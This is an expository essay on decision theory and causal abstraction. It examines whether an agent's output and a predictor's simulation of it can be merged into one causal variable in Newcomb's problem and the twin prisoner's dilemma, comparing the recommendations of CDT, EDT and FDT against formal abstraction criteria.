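# Treating an agent and a simulation of it as one variable in a causal model

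## What are the two computations, and what would treating them as one mean?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options. In a well-known family of its puzzles, a predictor works out what the agent will do and hands out rewards accordingly. One way to predict an agent is to run a copy of it. If the agent is a computer program, the predictor can run its source code on a description of the coming choice and note the answer. Later the agent reaches the real choice and runs the same code. The same algorithm has then run twice, at different places and times, and barring a hardware fault it has given the same answer.

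A causal model of this story can use two variables, one for each run of the algorithm, or a single variable, "what the algorithm outputs", that stands for both runs. The choice matters because it can reverse which act is recommended. A common way to evaluate an act is to set the variable for the act, work out what follows and compare the results, and this procedure recommends opposite acts under the two descriptions. Causal abstraction, the theory of when a coarse causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one, provides standards for judging whether the one-variable description is a fair summary of the two-variable one.

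### Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor

The most famous puzzle of the family is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. The agent knows all of this except what the forecast was.

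Two-boxers argue that the boxes' contents are already fixed, so taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the contents are. One-boxers reply that people who take one box tend to leave with $1 million and people who take both do not. Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the debate has lasted fifty-seven years without a consensus.

Nozick asked his readers to imagine a being in whose predictions they have enormous confidence. Whether this being has a copy of the agent depends on how it makes its predictions. A predictor who relies on the agent's age and school grades has none. Neal describes realistic predictors of this statistical kind that are accurate enough to raise the puzzle, but argues that only a predictor who simulates the participant's thoughts could be nearly perfect. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, had already singled out simulation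 as the predictive process "par excellence". The predictor builds a replica of the agent, places it in a copy of the agent's situation and watches whether it takes the thousand. For Lewis, the replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of bits in a computer.

### The causal model

A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from the values of other variables. Five variables are enough to model Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor. Throughout, 1 stands for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing.

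- D is the agent's source code. D = 1 is code that one-boxes on this problem, D = 2 code that two-boxes.
- S is the simulation's output.
- A is the agent's output, which is also what the agent does.
- B is the state of the opaque box, full or empty.
- P is the agent's payoff.

The equations are:

- S = D
- A = D
- B = full if S = 1, and empty if S = 2
- P = $1,000,000 if B is full (otherwise $0), plus $1,000 if A = 2

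D has no equation of this kind, because its value comes from outside the model. The equations run from cause to effect, so the code determines the simulation's output and not the reverse. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) builds a similar model of Newcomb's problem and marks this direction by writing ":=" instead of the equals sign. A appears in the equation for the payoff but not in the equations for S or B, because the prediction comes before the act.

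On their own, these equations allow two histories. If the code one-boxes, then S = 1 and A = 1, the box is full, and the agent gets $1,000,000. If the code two-boxes, then S = 2 and A = 2, the box is empty, and the agent gets $1,000. Any other combination requires an intervention, which sets a variable to a value by replacing its equation and leaving the others unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes this as overriding the usual causes of one variable without interfering with the processes that govern the others.

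Suppose the code one-boxes (D = 1) and an intervention sets A to 2. The intervention replaces the equation A = D with A = 2. The equation S = D is unchanged, so the simulation still outputs 1, the predictor still fills the box, and the agent gets $1,001,000. The same program has then output 1 in the simulation and 2 in front of the boxes. A cosmic ray that flipped the right bit in the agent's hardware would be a physical example of such an intervention.

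A modeller can also intervene on several variables at once, replacing the equation of each. Setting S and A in every combination gives four cases.

| Simulation's output S | Agent's output A | Opaque box B | Payoff P | Kind of setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | full | $1,000,000 | matched |
| 1 | 2 | full | $1,001,000 | mismatched |
| 2 | 1 | empty | $0 | mismatched |
| 2 | 2 | empty | $1,000 | matched |

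A setting is matched if the two copies give the same output and mismatched if they don't. The unaltered equations produce only matched settings. The highest and lowest payoffs in the table can be reached only by intervening on at least one copy.

The agent's best choice depends on whether we set A alone or set S and A together. Setting A alone leaves S unchanged. If S is 1, changing A from 1 to 2 raises the payoff from $1,000,000 to $1,001,000. If S is 2, the same change raises it from $0 to $1,000. Two-boxing therefore pays $1,000 more whatever S is. Setting S and A together, to the same value, gives $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so one-boxing pays $999,000 more. The rankings differ because the $1,000,000 depends on S, which changes only in the second case.

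Setting D would yield the same two payoffs as setting S and A together, since both outputs follow the code. Sjölander's comparison of decision theories uses roughly this intervention. A policy-maker instils a way of deciding in a whole population, and the predictor may pick up on the change. In his model, a theory that recommends one-boxing does better on average once its effect on the probability of a two-boxing forecast exceeds the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is one in a thousand with the usual sums. Which theory to instil is a reasonable question for a policy-maker, or for a programmer who has yet to write the agent. But the agent at the boxes already has its code and only has to work out what that code outputs.

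### What three theories recommend

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best causal consequences. The act is A, so CDT sets only A. Let p be the agent's probability that the simulation output 1. The expected payoff is p × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 for two-boxing, so CDT recommends two-boxing for every value of p.

A perfect predictor does not change that. Some one-boxers think it should, because the agent can then get only the million or the thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the causal reply that an agent who one-boxes is certain to get the million, yet would still have done better by taking both boxes. In the table, "would have done better" means moving from the first row to the second, which is a move from a matched setting to a mismatched one.

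Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news. It keeps every equation in place and considers what the agent would learn from its own act. Learning that A = 1 would reveal that D = 1, and therefore that S = 1 and the box is full, while learning that A = 2 would reveal that the box is empty. The expected payoffs are $1,000,000 for A = 1 and $1,000 for A = 2, so EDT recommends one-boxing. This calculation requires the agent to start with a nonzero probability for each act, because otherwise it could not condition on both. EDT would conflict with CDT even if the copy were much less accurate. Lewis calculated that, with these sums, the conflict begins once the agent puts the predictor's average reliability above 50.05 per cent.

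Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision function wherever it is computed. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare the agent and an accurate model of the agent to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both calculators must give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, and an agent who follows FDT likewise assumes that her decision function returns the same act in the simulation as in her own head. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, state the more general rule that when the agent imagines a different output, every instance of the function changes with it. S and A therefore change together, and FDT recommends one-boxing, which pays $999,000 more than two-boxing. If the predictor is right only 99 per cent of the time, Yudkowsky and Soares put the expected payoffs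 at $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. In their diagrams, the agent intervenes on a further variable, a logical node for the function's value, with arrows to both the act and the prediction.

EDT and FDT reach the same numbers here, but EDT bases them on what the act is evidence for, and FDT bases them on what it assumes would vary with the act. The two theories disagree in cases such as the smoking lesion, where there is no copy of the agent and a medical condition causes both the act and the bad outcome.

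The model above assumes that the agent knows its output is A, so it knows that it is the one standing at the boxes. Neal denies that a participant in a sufficiently faithful simulation scenario could know this. If consciousness depends on how a system works and not on its material, as functionalists hold, the simulated participant would also be conscious and could not tell itself from the real one. CDT itself then recommends one-boxing, because the participant's choice may be the one that causes the predictor to fill the box. This is a serious argument, but it changes what the agent believes about whether it is real or simulated, and it keeps S and A as separate variables.

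### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The same amounts appear in the twin prisoner's dilemma, which has no predictor. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the twin version, the other player reasons exactly as the agent does, in a separate room and without communication. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, each player receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing.

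Let A be the agent's choice and S the twin's, with 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. The agent's payoffs are then exactly the four in the table. Lewis got this match by describing each prisoner as choosing whether to take a thousand dollars, and as receiving a million if and only if the *other* prisoner leaves his thousand. The other prisoner then plays the role of the replica. The twin has winnings of its own, unlike the simulation, but the table lists only the agent's. CDT recommends defecting, while EDT and FDT recommend cooperating. Lewis sided with CDT in both puzzles, however alike the two prisoners are and however certain they are of deciding alike. Neal also favours defecting in ordinary prisoner's dilemmas, but doubts that they resemble the standard Newcomb problem as closely as Lewis thought.

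The twin case also makes it easier to see an ambiguity in intervening on the agent. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the two players identical source code and considers an intervention on the agent's policy, the function from what it observes to what it does. The story of the twins fits two readings of this intervention. It could change the physical result of compiling the code on this machine, which would leave the twin as it was, or it could change how the code compiles in all cases, which would change the twin too.

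### One variable in place of two

Suppose a modeller replaces S and A with a single merged variable for the algorithm's output, whose equation sets it equal to D. If the merged variable is 1, the box is full and the payoff is $1,000,000. If it is 2, the box is empty and the payoff is $1,000. An agent who treats this variable as its act and applies CDT's own procedure will one-box, because the second and third rows of the table have no counterpart in the new model. The agent cannot even consider taking both boxes after a forecast of one-boxing.

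Causal modellers routinely replace several things with one. *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* considers two instances of an agent running from the same source code. The essay starts by observing that calling running code an "agent" already abstracts away its loops, function calls and arithmetic. Its author suspects that this kind of abstraction is a separate way to reach something like FDT's conclusion, that each instance should act as if choosing for both. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) uses causal abstraction to specify when a group of agents can usefully be treated as a single agent.

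Not every replacement is faithful, however. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of replacing three variables with their sum, which is a mistake if settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. Replacing S and A with their sum fails this test, because the settings (1, 2) and (2, 1) both add up to 3, but one pays $1,001,000 and the other pays nothing. If only the matched settings (1, 1) and (2, 2) count, the sum does determine the outcome, since 2 always means $1,000,000 and 4 always means $1,000. This leaves open whether a modeller may replace S and A with one variable, and who decides which settings count.

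## Is one merged variable the same as a logical cause above both copies?

FDT and its predecessor, timeless decision theory, keep S and A as separate variables and place the logical node above them, with an arrow to every physical process that computes the agent's function. This node, F, represents what the agent's code outputs on this problem. The merged graph has no separate S or A. The two graphs are easy to confuse because an agent who treats the shared variable as its act will one-box under either, but they rest on different arguments and differ once hardware can fail.

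### Two calculators that still agree

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) argued for the logical node from the Markov condition, a rule that causal graphs have to obey. The sources of variation a graph leaves out must be independent of one another. If neither of two variables affects the other, but they still correlate once we know everything the graph shows as influencing them, the graph is missing a common cause.

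He illustrates the rule with dice. Someone rolls a die, writes the number on two sheets of paper, and sends one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. A helper at each place rolls another die and adds the two numbers. A graph with only the two local dice wrongly implies that the sums are independent. If the sum in Mongolia is 10, the number on the paper is at least 4, so the sum on Neptune cannot be 4. Adding a variable for the number on the paper corrects the graph. An observer who knows that number learns nothing more about the sum on Neptune from the sum in Mongolia.

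Yudkowsky then replaces the dice with two calculators that are about to compute 678 × 987. An observer inspects both transistor by transistor and confirms that they work, but does not do the multiplication herself. She has heard that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and gives each a probability of 50 per cent. She already knows every physical cause the two displays share, including any from the factory. If the displays had no other parents, she would have to treat them as independent, and give a probability of 25 per cent to the Mongolian calculator showing 669186 while the Neptunian one shows 669168. A ticket paying $100 in that event would be worth $25 to her. Yudkowsky points out that nobody in her position would pay ten cents for it. The displays therefore need another parent, and the only thing she is still unsure of is the product.

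Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. An agent named Andy runs on hardware that allows exact copying. The experimenters copy him at 7 a.m., run the copy, fill the box or leave it empty, and let Andy choose at 8 a.m. Andy's state at 7 a.m. corresponds to D, the copy's choice to S, and Andy's own choice to A. Yudkowsky's graph contains all three, plus a node for the output of Andy's decision process, which corresponds to F. Someone who knew Andy's complete state at 7 a.m. but could not work out what he would decide would still expect S and A to agree.

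Yudkowsky and Soares argue that shared history doesn't explain the agreement, because humans and aliens on different sides of the universe could discover arithmetic independently and their calculators would still agree. They say that two systems that compute the same function "subjunctively depend" on it, but they take no position on what sort of thing a function is.

### What if the agent knows all the physical facts?

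In the five-variable model, anyone who knows D also knows S and A, because D = 1 means code that one-boxes. Once D is known, no correlation between S and A remains, so the model doesn't need F. It needs F only if we separate the text of the code from what the code does. An agent may know every character of its program without having worked out whether the program one-boxes. That agent is uncertain about S and A but knows that they match, as with the two displays.

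Now suppose the agent knows the complete starting state and everything that follows from it. It then knows both outputs, so it has no shared uncertainty for F to represent. Yudkowsky accepts this, saying that a logically omniscient agent, one who knew every implication of its beliefs, would never be uncertain about a calculation. He presents the logical node as a way to manage without omniscience. He also says he is not claiming that computations exist Platonically. He thinks the node is justified simply because our uncertainty about a computation behaves like uncertainty about a cause.

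The leftover correlation therefore shows that a reasoner with limited computing power needs something like F to keep its probabilities coherent, but not that an agent can set F. A causal graph represents both which variables are independent and what would happen under interventions. The calculators provide evidence only about independence, because nobody can make 678 × 987 equal 669168 and then observe the displays.

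Adding F does not by itself favour one-boxing either. CDT requires an intervention on A, which removes the arrow from F to A, so two-boxing still pays $1,000 more. In the graphical version of CDT that Soares and Fallenstein describe, a single node represents the agent's action, and the advice changes only when that node is F instead of A. Yudkowsky treats this change as a further step, and notes that someone could use his diagrams to assign probabilities while rejecting his decision procedure. The step needs its own defence, such as the argument that CDT relies on impossible interventions.

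### When one copy fails

Suppose that each run of the code has an independent chance of one in a thousand of giving the wrong output. With a logical node, this is easy to model:

- S = F, unless the predictor's hardware fails
- A = F, unless the agent's hardware fails

If F = 1, the box is full with probability 0.999, and the agent takes the extra $1,000 by accident with probability 0.001, so the expected payoff is $999,001. If F = 2, the expected payoff is $1,999. The two copies disagree in about two of every thousand cases, but an agent who sets F still has an overwhelming reason to choose 1.

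Disagreements can also be informative. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, an earlier summary of the theory, describes three slightly unreliable calculators computing 123 × 456. Two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086. We would conclude that the product is probably 56,088 and that the third calculator has made an error. In the graph, the displays are evidence about F, and F is evidence about any display we have not yet seen.

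Neither value of the merged variable represents a case where the simulation one-boxes and the agent, because of a cosmic ray, does not. A modeller could add values for such mismatches, but the variable would then be the pair (S, A) under another name, and CDT would again allow changing one member of the pair while holding the other fixed. Merging also doesn't explain why the copies agree, because it represents both with a single value.

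Timeless decision theory merges some mathematical facts, but not physical outputs. Suppose the predictor runs a faster program that provably gives the same answer as Andy's. Yudkowsky uses one logical node for both computations, because each result implies the other, and keeps the physical outputs as separate variables below that node. If the predictor's method is only very likely to give the right answer, he draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction, with some probability of error. He admits that this is somewhat ad hoc, and suspects that such graphs do not suit uncertainty about related mathematical claims.

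### Why F has no cell

Causal abstraction cannot justify F as a summary of the physical model if F is purely mathematical. In constructive abstraction, the kind that clusters variables together, each high-level variable stands for a cell of low-level ones. *Abstracting Causal Models* requires every cell to contain at least one variable, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) likewise requires "non-overlapping, non-empty cells". The variables in the physical model are the code, the two outputs, the box and the payoff. A purely mathematical F stands for none of these, so its cell would be empty.

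Giving F the cell {S, A} does not fix the graph, because cells cannot overlap and the high-level S and A would have no low-level variables left to summarise. F would lose both of its children and become the merged variable.

*Abstracting Causal Models* contains a similar case, in which any causal model gains a new variable, X\*, that is a parent of all the others. If X\* = 1, the other variables behave as before, and if X\* = 0, they behave in some arbitrary way. Under one of the looser definitions in the paper, the enlarged model counts as a transformation of the original, because every low-level state can map to a state with X\* = 1. This is a poor result because the supposedly high-level model is more detailed than the low-level one, and nothing in the original corresponds to X\* = 0. The paper therefore requires every high-level state to have at least one low-level counterpart.

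A logical node for a fixed program is in much the same position. If the program one-boxes, no correct run of it corresponds to F = 2. The parallel is imperfect because F = 2 has a definite consequence, two outputs of 2, which a modeller can produce by intervening on S and A.

This does not refute FDT, which adds F to the physical account rather than using it to summarise that account. But it does mean that nobody can defend F by appeal to abstraction alone. A modeller could include F in the low-level model from the start and give the high-level F the cell {F}, but that would assume F rather than support it. For abstraction to support F, the cell has to contain physical variables. The plausible choices are the source code D and the pair of outputs {S, A}.

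### The code or the pair of outputs?

In the original problem, setting D gives the same payoffs as setting the pair (S, A). Setting D = 2 may change the code, while setting (S, A) = (2, 2) does not, but the code affects the payoff only through S and A.

That changes if D has another effect. Suppose the agent could have one of two programs, the two-boxing program happens to be longer, and the predictor pays an extra $2,000,000 to any agent with the longer program. She decides on this payment by measuring the file, without running it. The payoff equation now includes an additional $2,000,000 if D = 2.

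| Intervention | Payoff if the code was D = 1 | Payoff if the code was D = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Set (S, A) = (1, 1) | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Set (S, A) = (2, 2) | $1,000 | $2,001,000 |
| Set D = 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Set D = 2 | $2,001,000 | $2,001,000 |

An agent who sets the pair gets $999,000 more by choosing 1, whichever program it has, while an agent who sets D gets $1,001,000 more by choosing 2. F gives the same answer as the pair here, because imagining a different output for a program does not change its length.

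A defender of FDT could object that the new problem is unfair. Yudkowsky designed his theory for "decision-determined" problems, in which the outcome depends on no property of the agent except the type of decision it makes. Yudkowsky and Soares are also willing to call a problem unfair if it directly rewards agents for their decision procedures, as a bonus for a long program does. Unfairness may make the problem a poor test of a decision theory, but the problem can still show that D and {S, A} are different variables.

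Some proposals do have the agent set something like D. *Decision theory*, a 2009 essay, describes agents who choose as if setting their own "innards". They one-box because a predictor who scans their brains and finds one-boxing innards would fill the box. The essay distinguishes them from agents who set a mathematical computation, as in timeless decision theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of FDT in which the agent imagines having a different decision function, instead of imagining a different output for its actual function. This seems to avoid a logical impossibility, since a given program can only output what it does output, but a different program can output something else. They reject the variant because the predictor has modelled the agent's actual function. To get the right prediction, the agent would also have to imagine the predictor's model behaving as if the actual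 function were different, which brings back the impossibility.

Setting D in the five-variable model avoids this problem only because D comes before the copying, so both outputs follow from the new code. If someone replaced the agent's program after the predictor had copied it, only A would change. An agent who sets D when it is already at the boxes is therefore reasoning about a change in its own past.

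D also requires the two programs to have a common origin. If humans and aliens write equivalent programs independently, there are two code variables, and setting one does not change the other. A modeller could still propose to merge the two outputs. Like F, though, D is a parent of S and A, which remain separate, so a fault can affect one and not the other.

The pair is closer to F in its effects, but only for the outputs that the modeller has put in the cell. Suppose a gambler runs a third copy of the program to bet on the agent's choice. Setting F also changes that copy's output, but setting S and A does not. FDT's phrase "wherever it is computed" automatically includes the gambler's copy, while a merged variable includes it only if the modeller has listed it.

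### Garrabrant on copies in causal graphs

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks causal graphs are partly responsible for these difficulties. In the AXRP interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he explains that when one agent simulates another, we naturally want copies of the same structure at several places in the causal story. The framework of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causal graphs, does not handle such copies well. Garrabrant is most interested in Pearl's methods for inferring the direction of causal influence from statistical data, and he says they work much less well when some variables are deterministic functions of others.

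With the simulating predictor, for example, as long as nothing goes wrong, the box is full exactly when S = 1 and also exactly when A = 1. No amount of data from successful runs would be enough to tell which of the two the box depends on.

Garrabrant goes further. He holds that a variable is nothing real beyond its information content, so if X and X′ are copies of each other, it makes no sense to ask whether Y depends on X or on X′. If he had to use graphs, he would represent the "logical entanglement" between a thing and a model of it with an undirected line. His own framework, finite factored sets, drops graphs and builds other variables from a chosen set of basic ones. When his interviewer raises Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, Garrabrant describes what the agent does as a single "variable-ish thing" that goes into both the filling of the box and the choice. That sounds more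 like the merged variable than like F, although he does not say whether separate outputs remain below it.

A causal decision theorist would reply that the question about X and X′ does make sense for S and A. If a cosmic ray flips the agent's output and the box stays full, the box depended on S. Garrabrant grants that two real calculators are not deterministically related, but says that they more or less are relative to his high-level model of the situation, and that it is useful for such models to work well with determinism. He made these remarks in conversation, not as a worked-out argument, and he is unsure whether determinism is the real crux. But if he is right about high-level models, the dispute over S and A depends on whether a model of Newcomb's problem has to include the cosmic ray.

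## When can several variables be replaced by one, and do the agent and its simulation qualify?

If a model of Newcomb's problem must include the cosmic ray and every other way of setting the two outputs, then S and A can share a variable only if some rule for combining their values keeps everything that matters to the box and the payoff. Causal abstraction has several definitions of what such a rule must satisfy, and Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, see no consensus on which definition suits which situation. Constructive abstraction is the version made for replacing a group of variables with one. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern introduced it in *Abstracting Causal Models* and suspected that it would be the most common kind in practice.

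### Cells, value maps and interventions

A constructive abstraction relates a detailed low-level model to a coarser high-level one. The modeller sorts the low-level variables into non-overlapping cells, one for each high-level variable, plus a leftover cell for any variables that the high-level model omits. Each cell except the leftover one has a value map, which assigns a high-level value to each setting of the cell's variables. Every high-level value must be assigned to at least one setting. Together, the value maps turn any complete low-level state into a complete high-level state.

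*Abstracting Causal Models* gives the example of an election in which 99 people vote for or against a proposition, and a campaign can run two advertisements to sway them. The low-level model has a variable for every vote. The high-level model divides the voters into three groups of 33 and records only how many members of each group voted yes. The value map for a group counts its yes votes.

The two models also have to agree about interventions, so the modeller needs to know which high-level intervention corresponds to which low-level one. In an earlier definition, by Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), the modeller could choose this correspondence separately. Beckers and Halpern object that a convenient choice can hide essential differences between the models, and they derive the correspondence from the value maps instead:

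1. Take a low-level intervention and list every low-level state in which the variables it sets have the values it gives them. All other variables may take any value, including values that the equations would never produce.
2. Apply the value maps to every state on the list.
3. Check whether the resulting high-level states are exactly the ones that agree with some high-level intervention. If so, that intervention is the counterpart. If not, there is no counterpart.

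Setting all 33 votes in a group to yes produces every high-level state in which the group's total is 33, so its high-level counterpart is setting the total to 33. Setting a single vote to yes leaves any total from 1 to 33 possible. A high-level intervention can only fix the total at one value or leave it unrestricted, so setting a single vote has no counterpart. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) calls such a change only a partial intervention on the high-level variable.

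Sometimes the list in step 2 contains every high-level state. The low-level intervention then corresponds to the empty intervention, which sets no variables. This causes much of the trouble described below.

For every low-level intervention that has a counterpart, two routes to a high-level state have to give the same result. One route is to intervene in the low-level model, solve its equations and then summarise the outcome with the value maps. The other is to summarise the intervention and then solve the high-level equations. In symbols, the requirement is

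τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(u′, ω(i)).

Here i is the low-level intervention, ω(i) is its high-level counterpart, and τ applies all the value maps at once. The values that come from outside the low-level model are u, and the corresponding outside values in the high-level model are u′. M_L and M_H give the states that result from solving each model's equations. The equality must hold for every u. A constructive abstraction also needs every high-level intervention to be the counterpart of at least one low-level intervention.

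The requirement is hard to meet because one high-level intervention usually corresponds to many low-level ones. Beckers and colleagues discuss a model of El Niño in which winds over the equatorial Pacific affect sea surface temperature. Each value of the high-level wind variable stands for many detailed wind maps, and all of those maps must have the same effect on the high-level temperature variable.

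### An average that works

In another example from *Abstracting Causal Models*, several effects each depend on a weighted sum of several causes, plus noise from outside the model. The modeller wants to keep only the average cause and the average effect. This works if the weights of each cause, added up over all the effects, come to the same sum. (If the weights form a matrix with a column for each cause, every column must have the same sum.)

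A small case without noise shows why:

- Y₁ = X₁ + 3X₂
- Y₂ = 2X₁

The weights of X₁ are 1 and 2, and those of X₂ are 3 and 0, so both columns sum to 3. A unit of either cause adds 3 to the total of the effects, and it makes no difference which cause the unit came from. If X₁ = 4 and X₂ = 0, the effects are 4 and 8. If X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 4, they are 12 and 0. The average cause is 2 and the average effect is 6 both times, so the high-level model can say that the average effect is three times the average cause. In general, with n causes, m effects and a column sum of a, the total effect is a times the total cause, and dividing by the numbers of variables gives

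average effect = (an/m) × average cause + average noise.

If the weight of X₁ in Y₂ rises from 2 to 5, the columns sum to 6 and 3. The setting (4, 0) then gives effects of 4 and 20, which average 12, while (0, 4) still gives an average of 6. Both settings have an average cause of 2, so no high-level equation can get both results right.

The individual effects differ between (4, 0) and (0, 4) even in the version that works. This difference doesn't matter, because the high-level model includes only the average effect. Whether a modeller may merge two settings therefore depends on what else the high-level model includes.

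The example also shows a weakness in how the definition handles interventions. Suppose we set X₁ alone. X₂ can still be any number, so the average cause can be too, and by the three steps above the counterpart of setting X₁ is the empty intervention, which sets nothing. Yet setting X₁ does change the average. The paper says that only interventions on all the causes, all the effects, both or neither have counterparts, but its own derivation gives setting X₁ alone a counterpart as well. The example works only if the modeller restricts interventions to whole cells.

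Beckers and Halpern point out the same problem in a different example. The low-level variables are an object's velocity, height and mass, and the high-level variables are its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass counts as setting neither energy, because the object could still have any pair of energies, depending on its velocity and height. But if the object already has a velocity and a height, doubling its mass doubles both energies.

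Lorenz and Tull avoid this problem by starting with an intervention on a high-level variable and matching it with interventions on the whole cell below, so they never have to consider setting only part of a cell. Checking S and A against both versions can show whether a failure comes only from the treatment of partial interventions.

### Merging variables and merging values

Geiger and colleagues show that a modeller can build any such arrangement of cells and value maps in three steps. The first drops the variables in the leftover cell. The second, a variable merge, replaces the variables in each remaining cell with one variable whose value is the list of their values. The third, a value merge, treats some of those lists as the same value.

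*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) gives an example of merging both variables and their values. A nutrition study records the carbohydrates, fat and protein in each dish. Merging these three variables gives a single variable whose values are triples of amounts. Triples with the same total calories are then merged into one value, counting 4 calories per gram of carbohydrate or protein and 9 per gram of fat. A dish with 5 grams of carbohydrate alone therefore has the same value as one with 5 grams of protein alone, 20 calories.

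Merging variables keeps all the information about the state, but it creates a causal cycle if a variable outside the cell lies causally between two variables inside it. The merged variable would then be both a cause and an effect of the one in between. Xia and Bareinboim rule out such cells, while Geiger and colleagues allow models with causal cycles. S and A pass the stricter test because the box B depends on S but does not affect A, since the agent cannot see inside the box. If it could, B might affect A, and the cell {S, A} would then fail.

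Merging values is riskier. A modeller can safely treat crimson and scarlet as one value for a bird that pecks at anything red, but not for a bird that pecks only at crimson. The general rule, which Xia and Bareinboim call the abstract invariance condition, is that two settings may share a high-level value only if everything downstream responds to both in the same way, as far as the high-level model records. They prove that a high-level model can match the low-level one on observations, interventions and counterfactuals if and only if this condition holds, either for the low-level model itself or for another that agrees with it on all three.

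Their example of a failure is total cholesterol. In a simplified model, a person can have high or low levels of HDL, which protects against heart disease, and of LDL, which promotes it. High LDL with low HDL gives a 90 per cent chance of heart disease, and low LDL with high HDL gives 10 per cent. Both settings have the same total, so setting the total to that value has no single effect on heart disease. Subtracting HDL from LDL works better because the difference gives the two mixed settings separate values and merges "both high" with "both low", which carry the same 10 per cent risk in this model.

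### Four ways to merge the two outputs

We now put S and A in one cell and call the merged variable M. The code D still comes from outside the model, and the box B and the payoff P keep their own cells and all their values. For now, the value map must give a value to each of the four settings of S and A, and every intervention is available.

| Value map | S=1, A=1 | S=1, A=2 | S=2, A=1 | S=2, A=2 |
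|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Keep only S | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Use one value for both mismatches | 1 | mismatched | mismatched | 2 |
| Keep the pair | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |
| *Payoff* | *$1,000,000* | *$1,001,000* | *$0* | *$1,000* |

**Keeping only A** fails, though it is a natural choice if "what the algorithm outputs" means what the agent does. Setting S alone leaves A free to be 1 or 2, so the high-level model treats it as an empty intervention. Suppose the code two-boxes. With no intervention, the box is empty and the agent gets $1,000. If we set S to 1, the predictor fills the box and the agent, who still two-boxes, gets $1,001,000. The high-level model would have to predict both outcomes from the same code and the same empty intervention. Considering only whole cells does not help, because the joint settings (1, 1) and (2, 1) both become M = 1,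 although the box is full in the first and empty in the second.

**Keeping only S** always gets the box's contents right, because they depend only on S. But setting A alone now counts as setting nothing. If the code one-boxes and we set A to 2, the payoff rises from $1,000,000 to $1,001,000, and the high-level model can't represent the increase. The joint settings (1, 1) and (1, 2) cause the same problem, because the high-level model treats them as identical even though their payoffs differ. The error is only $1,000, but the argument for two-boxing depends entirely on that difference.

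**Using one value for both mismatches** treats the copies alike and allows them to differ, but it fails when an intervention sets both copies. This value map groups the settings just as the sum of S and A does, and the box is full in one mismatched setting and empty in the other. "Mismatched" is therefore ambiguous in the same way as a total cholesterol of 1. The map does solve the problem with partial interventions: setting S to 1 leaves M as either 1 or "mismatched", which is neither a single value nor all three, so the intervention has no counterpart.

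*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) later relaxed the theory in a way that can give ambiguous values like this one a meaning. In one of its examples, two cheap insurance plans have very different chances of getting a claim approved, 0.9 and 0.1. The paper proposes treating "put the customer on a cheap plan" as a lottery over the two plans. Reading "mismatched" this way requires odds for the two mismatched settings. If the hardware never fails, neither setting ever occurs, and the model supplies no odds. If each copy has the same small, independent chance of failing, the two settings are equally likely, and setting M to "mismatched" is worth $500,500 on average. That average doesn't show whether the predictor expected one-boxing from an agent who then took both boxes, which is the point in dispute.

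**Keeping the pair** does work, because it merges the variables without merging any values, so no two settings can clash. The high-level equations set M to (D, D), fill the box if the first member is 1, and add $1,000 if the second is 2. But M now records two outputs, so when M is (1, 2), the algorithm has no single output.

This variable doesn't lead to FDT's advice either. An agent who treated M as its act and chose the value with the best consequences would choose (1, 2), which means one-boxing in the simulation and two-boxing in front of the boxes, for $1,001,000. According to CDT, EDT and FDT, the agent can't choose that combination.

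### Four payoffs need four values

These failures all occur because any two of the four joint settings lead to different payoffs. If two settings shared a value of M, setting M to that value would have to produce both payoffs at once. This rules out 14 of the 15 ways to sort the four settings into groups, leaving only the one that keeps every setting separate. The two-valued variable that seemed to favour one-boxing is therefore ruled out too. It has to treat the setting (1, 2) as either 1 or 2, and neither value gives that setting's payoff of $1,001,000.

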